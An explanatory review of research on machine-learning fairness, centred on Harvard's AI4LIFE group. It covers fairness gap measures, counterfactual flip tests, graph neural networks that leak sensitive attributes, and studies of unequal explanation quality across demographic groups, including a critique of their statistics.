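# AI4LIFE's research on fairness: unequal explanation quality and fair graph representations

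## Fairness measures, model explanations and graph networks

AI4LIFE is a research group at Harvard University that studies how to make machine learning trustworthy. Two of its papers are about fairness. One is about whether software explains a model's decisions about people equally well for every demographic group. The other is about whether designers can keep a model that learns from a network of people from using those people's sensitive attributes (recorded traits such as sex, race or age).

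Himabindu Lakkaraju, who leads AI4LIFE and holds posts in Harvard's Business School and computer science department, worked on both model explanations and graph networks. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), by a team from Harvard, Brown University and the Université du Québec à Montréal, examines unequal explanation quality. Lakkaraju worked on graph networks with Marinka Zitnik, who runs another Harvard laboratory. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) presents NIFTY, a method for training graph networks so that their outputs change little when someone alters a person's sensitive attribute.

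### Gaps between groups

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans for 50 men and 50 women. Only some of the applicants would repay.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50 | 50 | |
| Approvals | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) | 20 points |
| Applicants who would repay | 40 | 25 | |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 28 (70%) | 15 (60%) | 10 points |

The statistical parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share who receive the favourable prediction, here 20 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, counted only among people whose true outcome is favourable. Here those are the people who would repay, and the gap is 10 points. Let ŷ be the prediction and y the true outcome, each 1 if favourable, and let s be the sensitive attribute, which is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If r is a group's rate of favourable predictions,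 and q is that rate among its members whose true outcome is favourable, the definitions are:

$$\Delta_{SP} = |r_0 - r_1| \qquad \text{where } r_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g)$$

$$\Delta_{EO} = |q_0 - q_1| \qquad \text{where } q_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g,\, y=1)$$

Reducing one gap can widen the other. A bank with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 40 men and 25 women who would repay. Its opportunity gap would be zero, but its parity gap would rise to 30 points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the equal opportunity measure partly because they saw no discrimination in a prediction that matches the actual outcome. They also pointed out that a bank can close the parity gap by choosing men carefully and women carelessly, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This could happen without ill will if the bank had little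 data on women.

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) objected that the outcome itself may carry discrimination. If a prejudiced employer turns away a qualified woman and she then defaults on a loan, a bank that correctly predicts her default passes on the employer's prejudice. Arrest records have the same problem, since police make more arrests where they patrol more. Which gap matters more therefore depends on how much one trusts the recorded outcomes, and neither formula can show how far to trust them.

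### Flipping a value and changing a cause

Counterfactual fairness applies to individuals and requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if their sensitive attribute had been different. Agarwal and colleagues test this simply, by flipping the attribute's recorded value, holding everything else constant and running the model again. Their unfairness score is the percentage of test cases whose predicted label changes. If flipping the recorded sex changes 4 of the bank's 100 decisions, the score is 4%.

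The score does not separate gains from losses. For example, three women whom the bank refused might get the loan if they were men, and one man whom it approved might lose his if he were a woman. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two rates that separate these cases: the share of refusals that turn into approvals (3 of 50, or 6%) and the share of approvals that turn into refusals (1 of 50, or 2%).

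The larger limitation is that a flip changes only one entry in the data. A woman whose recorded sex becomes male keeps the salary and job history she built up as a woman. Kusner and colleagues' definition is more demanding. It needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises from the sensitive attribute and from unobserved background factors. One infers a person's background factors from their data, sets the attribute to its other value, and then recalculates every feature that depends on it. The prediction must have the same distribution before and after this change.

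Two later papers explain why this difference matters. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) argues that NIFTY's flipping unrealistically assumes that the attribute has no causal influence on other attributes or on the graph, and so produces people who could not exist. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) adds that without the links between features, counterfactual fairness becomes individual fairness, the older rule that similar people should get similar predictions.

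A model that passes the causal test can still fail the flip test, even though the flip test is weaker in the sense that it misses indirect influence. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from whether a driver owns a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other drivers. The preference for red can be written as X = A + U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. A model that uses X alone passes any flip test because race is not an input, yet it overcharges the group. A model that computes X − A recovers U and treats everyone correctly, but flipping A while holding X fixed changes its output by one unit, so it can fail the flip test badly.

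They found something similar in real data from a survey of 21,790 American law students. A model that predicted first-year grades without using race or sex would score zero on a flip test. But when the researchers regenerated the students' earlier grades and entrance scores as if their race had been different, the model's predictions still changed, though less than those of a model that used race directly. Changing sex made little difference because sex only weakly influenced those scores. Models that met the causal definition had somewhat larger prediction errors (0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.873 for the model with every feature).

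All of this depends on the causal model being right, and Kusner and colleagues concede that nobody can fully test one, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. The flip test doesn't need this assumption, which is probably its main attraction. A low unfairness score shows that the recorded value seldom decides a case by itself, but not how salary and job history affect the decision.

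### How the explanation methods work

A post hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after a trained model has made its prediction. The methods in the 2022 paper are local, meaning they explain one prediction at a time. Each method scores how much every input feature mattered to the prediction. For a refused loan, income might get a large score and postcode a small one.

One family of methods perturbs the input and fits a simple model nearby. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works in this way. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the original model f on each. It then fits a linear model g to the results, giving the copies closest to the real applicant the most weight. In the usual notation it minimises

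$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

where x is the applicant, z runs over the altered copies and π is the weight for closeness. A cap on the number of features keeps g readable, and its coefficients are the explanation. SHAP belongs to the same family. It also fits a simple model to perturbed inputs, but aims for scores that follow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the contributors.

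Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations to have local fidelity, meaning that g should behave like f near the input. They admitted that this may be impossible, because no linear approximation will be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant. The same method can therefore produce a faithful explanation for one applicant but not for another.

Another family of methods uses the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. The vanilla gradient method uses the gradient at the input itself. The result tends to be noisy because a complex model's gradient can change sharply over tiny distances. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from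 a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. The scores then sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline.

Explanation methods can disagree even on a toy model. Suppose the model multiplies two features, with values 3 and 2, to give an output of 6. The vanilla gradient gives the features scores of 2 and 3, respectively. Integrated Gradients, starting from zero, gives them 3 and 3, which add up to the output. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things.

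*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021), another paper from Lakkaraju's group, links the two families by proving that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME converge on the same explanation as the number of perturbed copies grows. (This is Sushant Agarwal, not Chirag Agarwal of the NIFTY paper.) The proof requires both methods to draw their copies from the same bell-shaped distribution, and the variant drops LIME's closeness weights and its cap on features, so the theorem does not cover LIME as it is ordinarily used.

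### Revealing unfairness, and explaining equally well

Explanations can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. But explanations can fail to reveal unfairness, such as a model's reliance on race. Dai and colleagues review work in which researchers built unfair models whose bias LIME and SHAP fail to show, and rule-based explanations that make an unfair decision look reasonable.

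They ask instead whether a method explains equally well for each group. They imagine a model that helps doctors diagnose disease but relies on irrelevant features such as the hospital's name. For male patients, the explanations are accurate, so doctors notice the problem and use their own judgment. For female patients, the explanations wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose them more often. Women would be worse off even if the model were equally bad for both sexes, with no parity or opportunity gap in its predictions.

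Explanation disparity is a difference between groups in the average value of some measure of explanation quality, such as fidelity. A method that hides a model's use of race from every applicant has no disparity in that respect, but an auditor would learn nothing from it. Explanations can also be good enough on average to expose a biased model but noticeably worse for women. The doctor story is only an illustration, but Dai and colleagues did find disparities in some settings when they tested six methods on real datasets.

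### Message passing

A graph neural network (GNN) takes in people's features and a graph that records who is linked to whom. Each person is a node in the graph. The links may be friendships, or researchers may create them. In one of the graphs that Agarwal and colleagues built, links connect credit-card customers who have similar spending and payment patterns. For each node, the GNN computes a node representation, a vector of numbers that a classifier uses to make its prediction.

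It does so by message passing. In one step, the network computes a message from each neighbour v to the node u, aggregates the messages (by adding or averaging them, for instance), and updates the node's representation h by combining the result with what was there before:

$$h_u^{k} = \mathrm{UPD}\Big(\mathrm{AGG}\big(\mathrm{MSG}(h_u^{k-1}, h_v^{k-1})\big),\; h_u^{k-1}\Big)$$

Here k counts the steps. A second step brings in information from the neighbours' neighbours.

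This can strengthen bias. Suppose women average 0.4 on a single feature and men average 0.6, with plenty of overlap. A woman whose own value is 0.6 looks like a typical man on this feature. If her four neighbours are women with values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and the update simply averages all five numbers, her new value is 0.44, close to the average for women. With two typical women and two typical men as neighbours, her new value would be 0.52, which reveals little about her gender. Averaging with neighbours from her own group therefore makes her value less individual and more typical of that group.

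*FMP* (2022) defines sensitive homophily as the fraction of links that join people with the same sensitive attribute. In *FairSIN*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) relate it to leakage of that attribute in a short theorem. They define a margin, which measures how strongly a person's features point to the right group rather than the wrong one, and then add the neighbours' average features to the person's own. Under their assumptions, the expected margin grows by a factor of 1 + (p − q), where p and q are the probabilities that a neighbour comes from the same group or the other one. If 80% of neighbours come from the same group, the factor is 1.6. However, a larger margin is only limited evidence of more leakage, because doubling every feature would also double the margin without adding any information.

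*BeMap* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports a more persuasive experiment. It used data from a Slovak social network to train a GNN and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that sees each person's features but not the graph. The two models had the same layer sizes, and neither received the sensitive attribute. The researchers then tried to guess that attribute from each model's internal representations. They could do no better with the MLP's than assign everyone to the majority group, but they did much better with the GNN's for people whose neighbours mostly belonged to the minority. This is evidence that message passing carries group membership into the representations, but not that it changes the decisions people receive.

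Deleting the sensitive attribute from the features is therefore not enough to ensure fairness. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026) still start from this point in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*. They also argue that how much a link matters does not depend on homophily alone. A link between two similar people probably matters more if one of them has very many connections, or if the two share a neighbour, because the same signal can then travel by several routes.

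The graph also limits what a flip test can detect. Flipping a person's recorded group doesn't change the links or other features, so any information these contain about the group stays in the representation. A GNN can therefore have an unfairness score of zero and still produce a wide parity gap.

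## The 2022 study of whether explanations are equally good for every group

Dai and colleagues imagine a doctor who gets accurate explanations for male patients and misleading ones for female patients. They measured explanation disparities on three real datasets to find out whether existing explanation methods behave this way. In a concurrent study, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured disparities in fidelity.

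A year earlier, *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021) had described one way such a gap could arise unintentionally. Dai and colleagues built a toy model that gives the favourable prediction to majority members who score above 5 and minority members who score above 6. When they ran LIME on this model, with the minority making up 27% of the population, it learned a threshold close to 5 for everyone. A minority member who scored 5.5 would then be refused, even though the explanation implied that 5.5 was enough. With two groups of equal size, they expected a threshold of about 5.5, which is wrong for both.

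The example is a little artificial. If the majority is coded as 1 and the minority as 0, the linear rule "score plus group is greater than 6" reproduces both thresholds exactly, so a linear explanation could have been right for everyone. Dai and colleagues suspected that LIME's preference for sparse linear models might be responsible. As a remedy, they tried penalising LIME for any difference between the model's statistical parity gap and that of the simple model LIME fits. They called the first results promising but offered the idea mainly to start a discussion.

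### Five measures of explanation quality

The 2022 study uses five measures. In the formulas below, x is a person's data, f(x) is the model's output, e(x) is the list of scores in the explanation, and T is the set of k features with the largest scores.

Ground truth fidelity is the most direct measure, but it requires knowing which features really matter. This is possible for logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights show what the model relies on. If G is the set of k features with the largest weights, then

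$$\text{ground truth fidelity}(x) = \frac{|T(x) \cap G|}{k}$$

Suppose the doctor's model relies mainly on age, blood pressure and the hospital's name. An explanation that lists fever, heart rate and age includes one of these three, so it scores 1/3.

A neural network has no such list of weights to check against, so the second measure, the prediction gap, tests the explanation indirectly. One leaves the top k features alone, adds random noise to all the others to make altered copies x′, and records how far the output moves on average:

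$$\text{prediction gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\big|f(x) - f(x')\big|$$

If the explanation has picked out the features that matter, changing the rest should make little difference. A larger prediction gap is therefore worse. (The name is unfortunate, because this gap belongs to one person. The explanation disparity is the difference between the two groups' average prediction gaps.)

The next two measures concern how much an explanation varies. Instability is the distance between the explanation for x and the explanation for a slightly altered copy x″. Inconsistency is the distance between two explanations of exactly the same input, which can differ because methods such as LIME draw their altered copies at random:

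$$\text{instability}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x''}\,\lVert e(x) - e(x'')\rVert \qquad \text{inconsistency}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e^{(1)}(x) - e^{(2)}(x)\rVert$$

Sparsity, finally, is the number of features whose scores exceed some cutoff t:

$$\text{sparsity}(x) = \#\{\,j : |e_j(x)| > t\,\}$$

A doctor can take in an explanation with three features more easily than one with fifteen.

### Design and results

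Dai and colleagues used three datasets: German Credit (bank customers and whether they repaid), Student Performance (school pupils and their grades) and COMPAS (American defendants and whether they reoffended). They trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network on each dataset and explained the predictions with six methods: LIME, SHAP, vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and MAPLE. MAPLE, like LIME, fits a linear model near the input, but it uses an ensemble of decision trees to decide which training examples count as near.

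They repeated all this on five random splits of each dataset, which gave five average values for each group. They then used a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be larger than another, and counted a disparity as significant if the p-value was below 0.05.

The study tested each measure on 36 combinations of three datasets, two models and six methods, except ground truth fidelity, which applies only to logistic regression and so has 18. That makes 162 tests in total. The last column below, which is not from the study, gives the number of significant results to expect if there were no disparities, calculated as explained further down.

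| Measure | Tests | Significant | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap | 36 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Ground truth fidelity | 18 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Instability | 36 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Inconsistency | 36 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Sparsity | 36 | 11 | 1.1 |
| All | 162 | 30 (18.5%) | 5.1 |

Disparities were fairly common for the prediction gap and sparsity, and rare for the other measures. The single disparity in inconsistency is what chance would produce. Some of the inconsistency tests could hardly have shown a disparity, since vanilla gradients and Integrated Gradients involve no random sampling and give each person the same explanation every time.

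The methods also differed. Out of 27 tests each, Integrated Gradients had significant disparities in nine (33.3%), SHAP in eight (29.6%) and MAPLE in one (3.7%). Integrated Gradients and SHAP differ by only one test, but the contrast with MAPLE is large enough to take seriously. However, a method with few disparities may be equally bad for everyone.

The one-test difference between SHAP and Integrated Gradients may be a counting error. The study's text reports 11 significant sparsity disparities, but its table of p-values has 12 entries below 0.05. The missing one appears to be SHAP on Student Performance with logistic regression (p = 0.016). Counting it would raise the overall total to 31. It would also put SHAP level with Integrated Gradients if the published figure for SHAP leaves it out too.

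A second discrepancy matters more for the interpretation. Dai and colleagues concluded that disparities are more likely when the model is complex and non-linear, and they wrote that 80% of the stability disparities occurred in the neural network. The table appears to show three of five, or 60%, with the other two in the logistic regression. That split is no evidence of a difference between the models.

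The results also don't establish that any one group is consistently worse off. Dai and colleagues do not say in their text which group gets the poorer explanations, and the p-values fit a two-sided test, which counts a gap in either direction. Thirty disparities could mean thirty cases where women or minorities get worse explanations, or a mixture that favours different groups in different settings. The doctor story suggests the first, but the reported tests are compatible with both.

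### How much five splits can show

*Permutation tests for experimental data* explains that the Mann-Whitney test is equivalent to replacing every value with its rank in the combined sample and running a permutation test on those ranks. Here there are ten values, five for each group. If group made no difference, all 252 ways of assigning five of the ten ranks to the first group would be equally likely. In the most extreme case, all five values for one group are larger than all five for the other. Either group could have the larger values, so this can happen in two ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

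Only two other p-values below 0.05 are possible. Comparing each of the first group's values with each of the second's gives 25 pairs. If one pair goes against the overall trend, p is 4/252, or 0.016. If two do, it is 8/252, or 0.032. With three it is 0.056, which is not significant. The chance of a false positive is therefore 3.2% per test rather than 5%, and 162 tests should produce about five false positives.

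Thirty is far more than five, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But some of the individual results might still be due to luck, and there is no way to tell which. The usual strict safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/162, or about 0.0003. None of the results could pass, because the smallest p-value the design allows is about 25 times too large. That limit comes from the number of splits, so failing the correction doesn't show whether the disparities exist. With eight splits, the smallest possible p-value would have been about 0.00016, and a sufficiently clean separation could have passed.

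The test also doesn't measure how big a disparity is. BLOPIG's *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test and a small sample size* (2013) shows that comparing the values 1 and 2 with 4 and 5 gives the same result as comparing them with 100 and 300. *How many biological replicates are needed in an RNA-seq experiment* notes that, for gene counts, once every value in one condition exceeds every value in the other, the p-value stays the same however far apart they are. So a disparity too small for any doctor to notice can get the lowest p-value in the table if it is consistent.

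A deeper problem is that the five splits are not independent samples. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people and each split uses a random 800 for training. Any two training sets will then share about 640 people. If the women in this dataset happen to be unusually hard cases, they will be hard cases in every split, and the test will show a disparity that might not appear in a new sample of women.

Statisticians have long known about this problem in a related setting, when comparing two learning algorithms on repeated splits. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, found that a t test on several random splits can be very likely to detect a difference that doesn't exist, and advised never using it. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* describes a later correction that adjusts the variance for the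 overlap between the splits. The Mann-Whitney test has no such adjustment. A low p-value here shows that a disparity recurs when the same dataset is reshuffled. More splits would not show whether it holds in the population the data came from.

The Mann-Whitney test may be too conservative here because it ignores the pairing in the data, where each split gives one value for each group from the same trained model. If some splits produce worse explanations for everybody, this adds noise that can hide a consistent difference between the groups. The standard rank test for paired data would not have helped, because with only five pairs its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so no difference could have been significant.

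### What the prediction gap measures

Eleven of the 30 significant results are for the prediction gap, which depends partly on how confident the model is. A disparity in this measure therefore does not seem to always point to a problem with the explanation method, although Dai and colleagues hold that any disparity in fidelity does.

Logistic regression adds up its weighted features to get the log-odds, a number that can take any value, and then squeezes the log-odds into a probability between 0 and 1. The squeezing is strongest near the ends. Take two loan applicants, one with a predicted probability of repayment of 0.5 and the other with 0.95. Suppose that noise in the less important features moves the log-odds by 0.2 for both of them. The first applicant's probability shifts by about 0.05, and the second's by only about 0.01. For small changes the shift is roughly

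$$|\Delta p| \approx p(1-p)\,|\Delta \text{log-odds}|$$

and the quality of the explanation appears nowhere in it. If one group has more applicants near 0.5, its average prediction gap will be larger even when every explanation is perfect.

The study's table appears to include a case of this. For logistic regression on German Credit, vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad both show no detectable disparity in ground truth fidelity (p = 1.0) but a significant one in the prediction gap (p = 0.032).

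The first result follows from the form of a logistic regression's gradient. The gradient of the predicted probability p is the list of weights multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor makes the scores smaller for confident predictions but never changes their order, so the top k features are correct for every applicant. SmoothGrad averages many such gradients and gets the same order. Both methods therefore have perfect ground truth fidelity for both groups.

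Everyone therefore has the same top k features, and the same features receive the noise, with the same weights for everyone. As long as the researchers draw the noise in the same way for each person, the log-odds move by similar amounts in both groups, and only the squeezing of log-odds into probabilities can make the prediction gaps differ. In this case, a significant fidelity disparity reflects where the two groups' probabilities lie, not a fault in the explanations. Because both methods select the same features, their two results amount to a single finding.

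In logistic regression, no combination of dataset and method shows a significant disparity on both fidelity measures. Some disagreement is understandable. If the third and fourth most important features have nearly equal weights, an explanation that swaps them loses ground truth fidelity at k = 3, but the prediction gap barely changes. Still, logistic regression is the only model where the prediction gap measure can be checked against ground truth, and the mismatch there is a poor basis for trusting it on the neural network, where it is the only measure available.

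The neural network's disparities may still be real. A network can rely on different features for different people, so an explanation method could choose features well for men and badly for women. The prediction gap would reflect this, but it would also reflect a difference in the network's confidence, and the two would look the same. Measuring the shift in log-odds instead of probability would remove the squeezing of probabilities near 0 and 1. Researchers could also compare only men and women with similar predicted probabilities. A disparity that remained after either check would be much better evidence against the explanation method.

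### Sparsity and the data

Sparsity accounts for another 11 of the significant results, or 12 according to the table. Dai and colleagues are more careful here and say that a disparity may be legitimate. A model might use only income to decide most men's loans but a combination of six features for most women's. A faithful explanation would have to be longer for women, and shortening it would make it less accurate. The disparity might then be a reason to criticize the model, but not the explanation method.

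The prediction gap and sparsity account for 22 of the 30 significant results, but disparities on these two measures are the hardest to attribute to the explanation method. Five of the other eight results concern stability, where about one would be expected by chance. These five stability results are probably the study's best evidence that some methods treat groups differently, although they are few and come from overlapping splits.

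Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that their datasets are limited, and German Credit has a further defect. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release, lists severe coding errors in the familiar version. The data cover 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, and one variable combines sex with marital status. Single men and non-single women share a code, so nobody can recover a customer's sex from it. Any comparison of "men" and "women" in these data therefore mixes the sexes. Mixing would normally blur a real difference more than create one, but we still can't treat a disparity between these mislabelled groups as one between men and women. German Credit accounts for 54 of the 162 tests, including the two prediction gap results above.

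The last limitation they name is that they tested no human subjects. The study measures properties of lists of numbers, and it doesn't show how large a difference in stability or fidelity would lead a doctor to make worse decisions about women than about men.

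## Later evidence on the size, causes and effects of explanation gaps

Dai and colleagues' 2022 tests could show that explanation disparities exist, but not how large they are, what causes them or whether they lead to worse decisions. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined all three questions. Later studies have looked further into the causes and moved from tabular data to text.

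### How large the gaps are

Balagopalan and colleagues mainly measured fidelity as how often a simple explanation model gives the same prediction as the original model. If the two agree for 95% of men and 90% of women, the fidelity gap is 5 percentage points. Their four datasets covered the incomes of 48,842 people, the bar exam results of 20,427 law students, deaths among 21,139 intensive-care patients and reoffending among 6,150 defendants. They compared men and women in the income and intensive-care data, and racial groups in the other two. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, neither of which received the attribute that defined the groups.

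They explained these models with LIME, SHAP and two global methods, each of which fits one simple model to the original model's predictions for everyone. One uses a shallow decision tree, and the other uses a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

Their summary puts the gaps between groups at up to 7%, but their detailed results include much larger ones. These are the average gaps for LIME and the neural network, in percentage points:

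| Dataset | Agreement | Ranking | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 20.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Bar exam (race) | 12.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Intensive care (sex) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Reoffending (race) | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Ranking (the AUROC) measures how reliably the explanation model scores people with a positive prediction above people with a negative one. Mean error is the average difference between the outputs of the explanation model and the model it explains, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. For logistic regression, LIME's agreement gaps never exceeded 2.4 points, probably because LIME uses linear models and logistic regression is itself nearly linear.

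The 20.6-point gap on the income data depends heavily on the choice of measure. The network and LIME's model count as agreeing only when their probabilities fall on the same side of 0.5. If the network gives a man a probability of 0.52 and LIME's model gives him 0.48, they disagree about the decision even though the probabilities are close. A group with many people near the cutoff will have more such disagreements, even if the numerical errors of LIME's model are no bigger for that group.

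The group sizes indicate that the worse-served group here was men. Their agreement was 6.9 points below the overall average and 20.6 points below the other group's. With two groups, the first gap equals the second multiplied by the better-served group's share of the cases, so that group made up about a third of them, as women do in the income data. With the global methods, too, no group consistently had the worst explanations. Across 16 combinations of dataset, model and method, the minority had the worst explanations in six, the majority in seven, and some other group in three.

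Balagopalan and colleagues also report that their gaps are statistically significant, but this means little for the small ones. They define the gap between groups as an absolute difference, which cannot be negative, and test whether it is greater than zero over five repetitions. Any five non-zero values pass this test, with p = 1/32 (about 0.03). The income gap is unlikely to be noise, because it is large and its standard deviation across the repetitions was only 2 points.

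SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every feature, because its scores then add up to the original model's output for the person in question. This doesn't show that SHAP credits the right features, and Dai and colleagues found disparities for it on other measures. When the researchers limited explanations to fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. Shortening explanations may therefore reduce accuracy more for one group than for another.

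### When an explanation hides a parity gap

Fidelity gaps matter partly because an auditor may see only the explanations and not the model. In their 2021 workshop paper, Dai and colleagues proposed that an explanation preserves group fairness if

$$|M(f) - M(E)| \le \varepsilon$$

where f is the original model, E is the explanation model, M is a fairness measure such as the parity gap, and ε is a small tolerance. They noted that this is awkward for LIME, which fits a separate model for each person. One could compute M on the altered copies that LIME makes around each person, but nobody knows the true outcomes for people who don't exist. An auditor could then check the parity gap but not the equal opportunity gap.

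Balagopalan and colleagues instead apply each person's explanation model to that person alone. They prove that the explanation model's parity gap minus the original model's equals the difference in mean error between the groups:

$$DP_E - DP_f = \overline{(E-f)}_{s=1} - \overline{(E-f)}_{s=0}$$

Here DP is the signed parity gap, group 1's average minus group 0's, and the bars denote averages within each group. The result follows from writing E(x) as f(x) plus an error, averaging within each group, and subtracting.

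Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while its explanation model approves 52% and 46%. The parity gap shrinks from 20 points to 6. The explanation model's mean error is −8 points for men and +6 for women, and the 14-point difference between these errors equals the reduction in the parity gap.

The theorem concerns the mean error in each group, which differs from how often the models disagree because wrong approvals and wrong refusals can cancel. If every error in the example goes in the same direction within each group, the explanation model agrees with the original for 92% of men and 94% of women. The fidelity gap is then only 2 points, yet the explanation hides most of the parity gap. Conversely, an explanation model that wrongly refuses 10 men in 100 and wrongly approves 10 others has a mean error of zero for men, although it agrees with the original for only 80% of them.

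The income data come close to this second case. LIME's mean errors for men and women differed by only 0.8 points, so by the theorem its models misstated the gap in average predicted probability by about that much. An auditor measuring only this gap would have been nearly right, but many men would still have received an explanation that implied the wrong decision.

### Causes and attempted repairs

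Because gaps were largest on the two datasets with the least fair models, Balagopalan and colleagues tried training fairer ones. On the law school data, they reduced the neural network's parity gap from 14% to 9%. The decision tree's agreement gap then fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its ranking gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0. They also retrained models on ten hospital features that contained almost no information about a patient's sex. Agreement gaps fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, but ranking gaps of up to 6.6 remained. The new models predicted death for only about 3% of patients, and ranking measures are sensitive to such imbalance. Information about group membership therefore seems to contribute to the gaps, but the evidence for this depends on which measure is used.

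Attempts to repair the explanation methods partly succeeded. For LIME, the researchers used Just Train Twice, a technique that fits the simple model once, gives more weight to the altered copies that the model gets wrong, and fits it again. The technique needs no group labels, which suits LIME because an altered copy of a person has no known group. Gaps narrowed for the neural network on three datasets but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. For the decision tree, the researchers balanced the groups by repeating examples from the smaller ones. This did little on most datasets, and it substantially widened the gap for logistic regression on the hospital data.

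Real datasets differ in too many ways to show why a repair works on one and fails on another. To change one property at a time, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated 20,000 cases in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* and used LIME to explain models trained on them. In one simulation, they varied the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%. In another, they created covariate shift by removing some of that group's cases from the training data, so the model was tested on unfamiliar values. In a third, they created concept shift by making the features predict the outcome differently in each group.

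The largest gaps all came from neural networks, but not from the same version of the network:

| Simulated problem | Largest reported gap, network with the sensitive attribute | Largest reported gap, network without it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept shift | 5.92% | 27.63% |
| Covariate shift | 4.52% | 0.84% |
| Unequal sample size | 1.6% | 0.19% |

In the strongest concept shift, one feature had a weight of 0.5 in the advantaged group and −1.5 in the other, so a higher value made the outcome more likely for the first group and less likely for the second. The network without the sensitive attribute could still estimate a person's group from this feature, which was related to group membership. Its rule for predicting the outcome would then have to change sharply where its estimate of the group changed, and LIME's linear model would approximate such a rule poorly. This is a likely reason for the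 27.63% gap, though the simulation does not isolate it. Logistic regression is too simple to learn the difference between the groups, which makes it easy to explain, and its gap never exceeded 0.55% under concept shift.

Sample size had little effect in Mhasawade and colleagues' simulation of it, where the same rule held for everyone, so a simple model that fitted the majority would also fit the minority. In the 2021 toy example, the two groups had different thresholds, and LIME learned one close to the majority's. Imbalance probably matters most when the groups have different rules and their relative sizes determine which rule the explanation reflects.

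These simulations suggest including the sensitive attribute in a complex model when it changes how other features predict the outcome, and leaving it out otherwise. The real income data support this less clearly. Mhasawade and colleagues found concept shift in those data, since working hours predicted income differently for men and women. Yet the neural network's fidelity gap was larger with sex included (7.8%) than without it (6.7%), the opposite of the simulated result. The researchers treated men as the disadvantaged group because men's incomes were harder to predict, which fits with LIME's explanations being worse for men.

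### Gaps in explanations of text

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to five language models: BERT, TinyBERT, RoBERTa, FairBERTa and GPT-2. The largest had about 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The paper used six explanation methods to score how much each word mattered to a prediction, and seven measures to assess the faithfulness, complexity and stability of these scores.

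The main dataset, GECO, consists of sentence pairs that differ only in words such as "he" and "she". The model has to identify the gender of either the whole sentence or its subject. With a second dataset, the model has to decide whether a sentence expresses a stereotype. A third consists of short texts made from defendants' COMPAS records.

Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female texts. Chance alone would produce about 5%. In 54.8% of the combinations, the difference was both significant and at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which Dhaini and colleagues counted as a considerable effect. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the 2022 study's 18.5%, but the rate is high partly because the task was to identify gender in 2,940 of the combinations.

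Dhaini and colleagues tested whether the gaps came from biased text in the models' earlier training. They gave BERT and GPT-2 random starting weights and trained them only on GECO, where the male and female sentences are otherwise identical. More than 80% of the runs still showed significant gaps, so the researchers concluded that the explanation methods themselves contribute.

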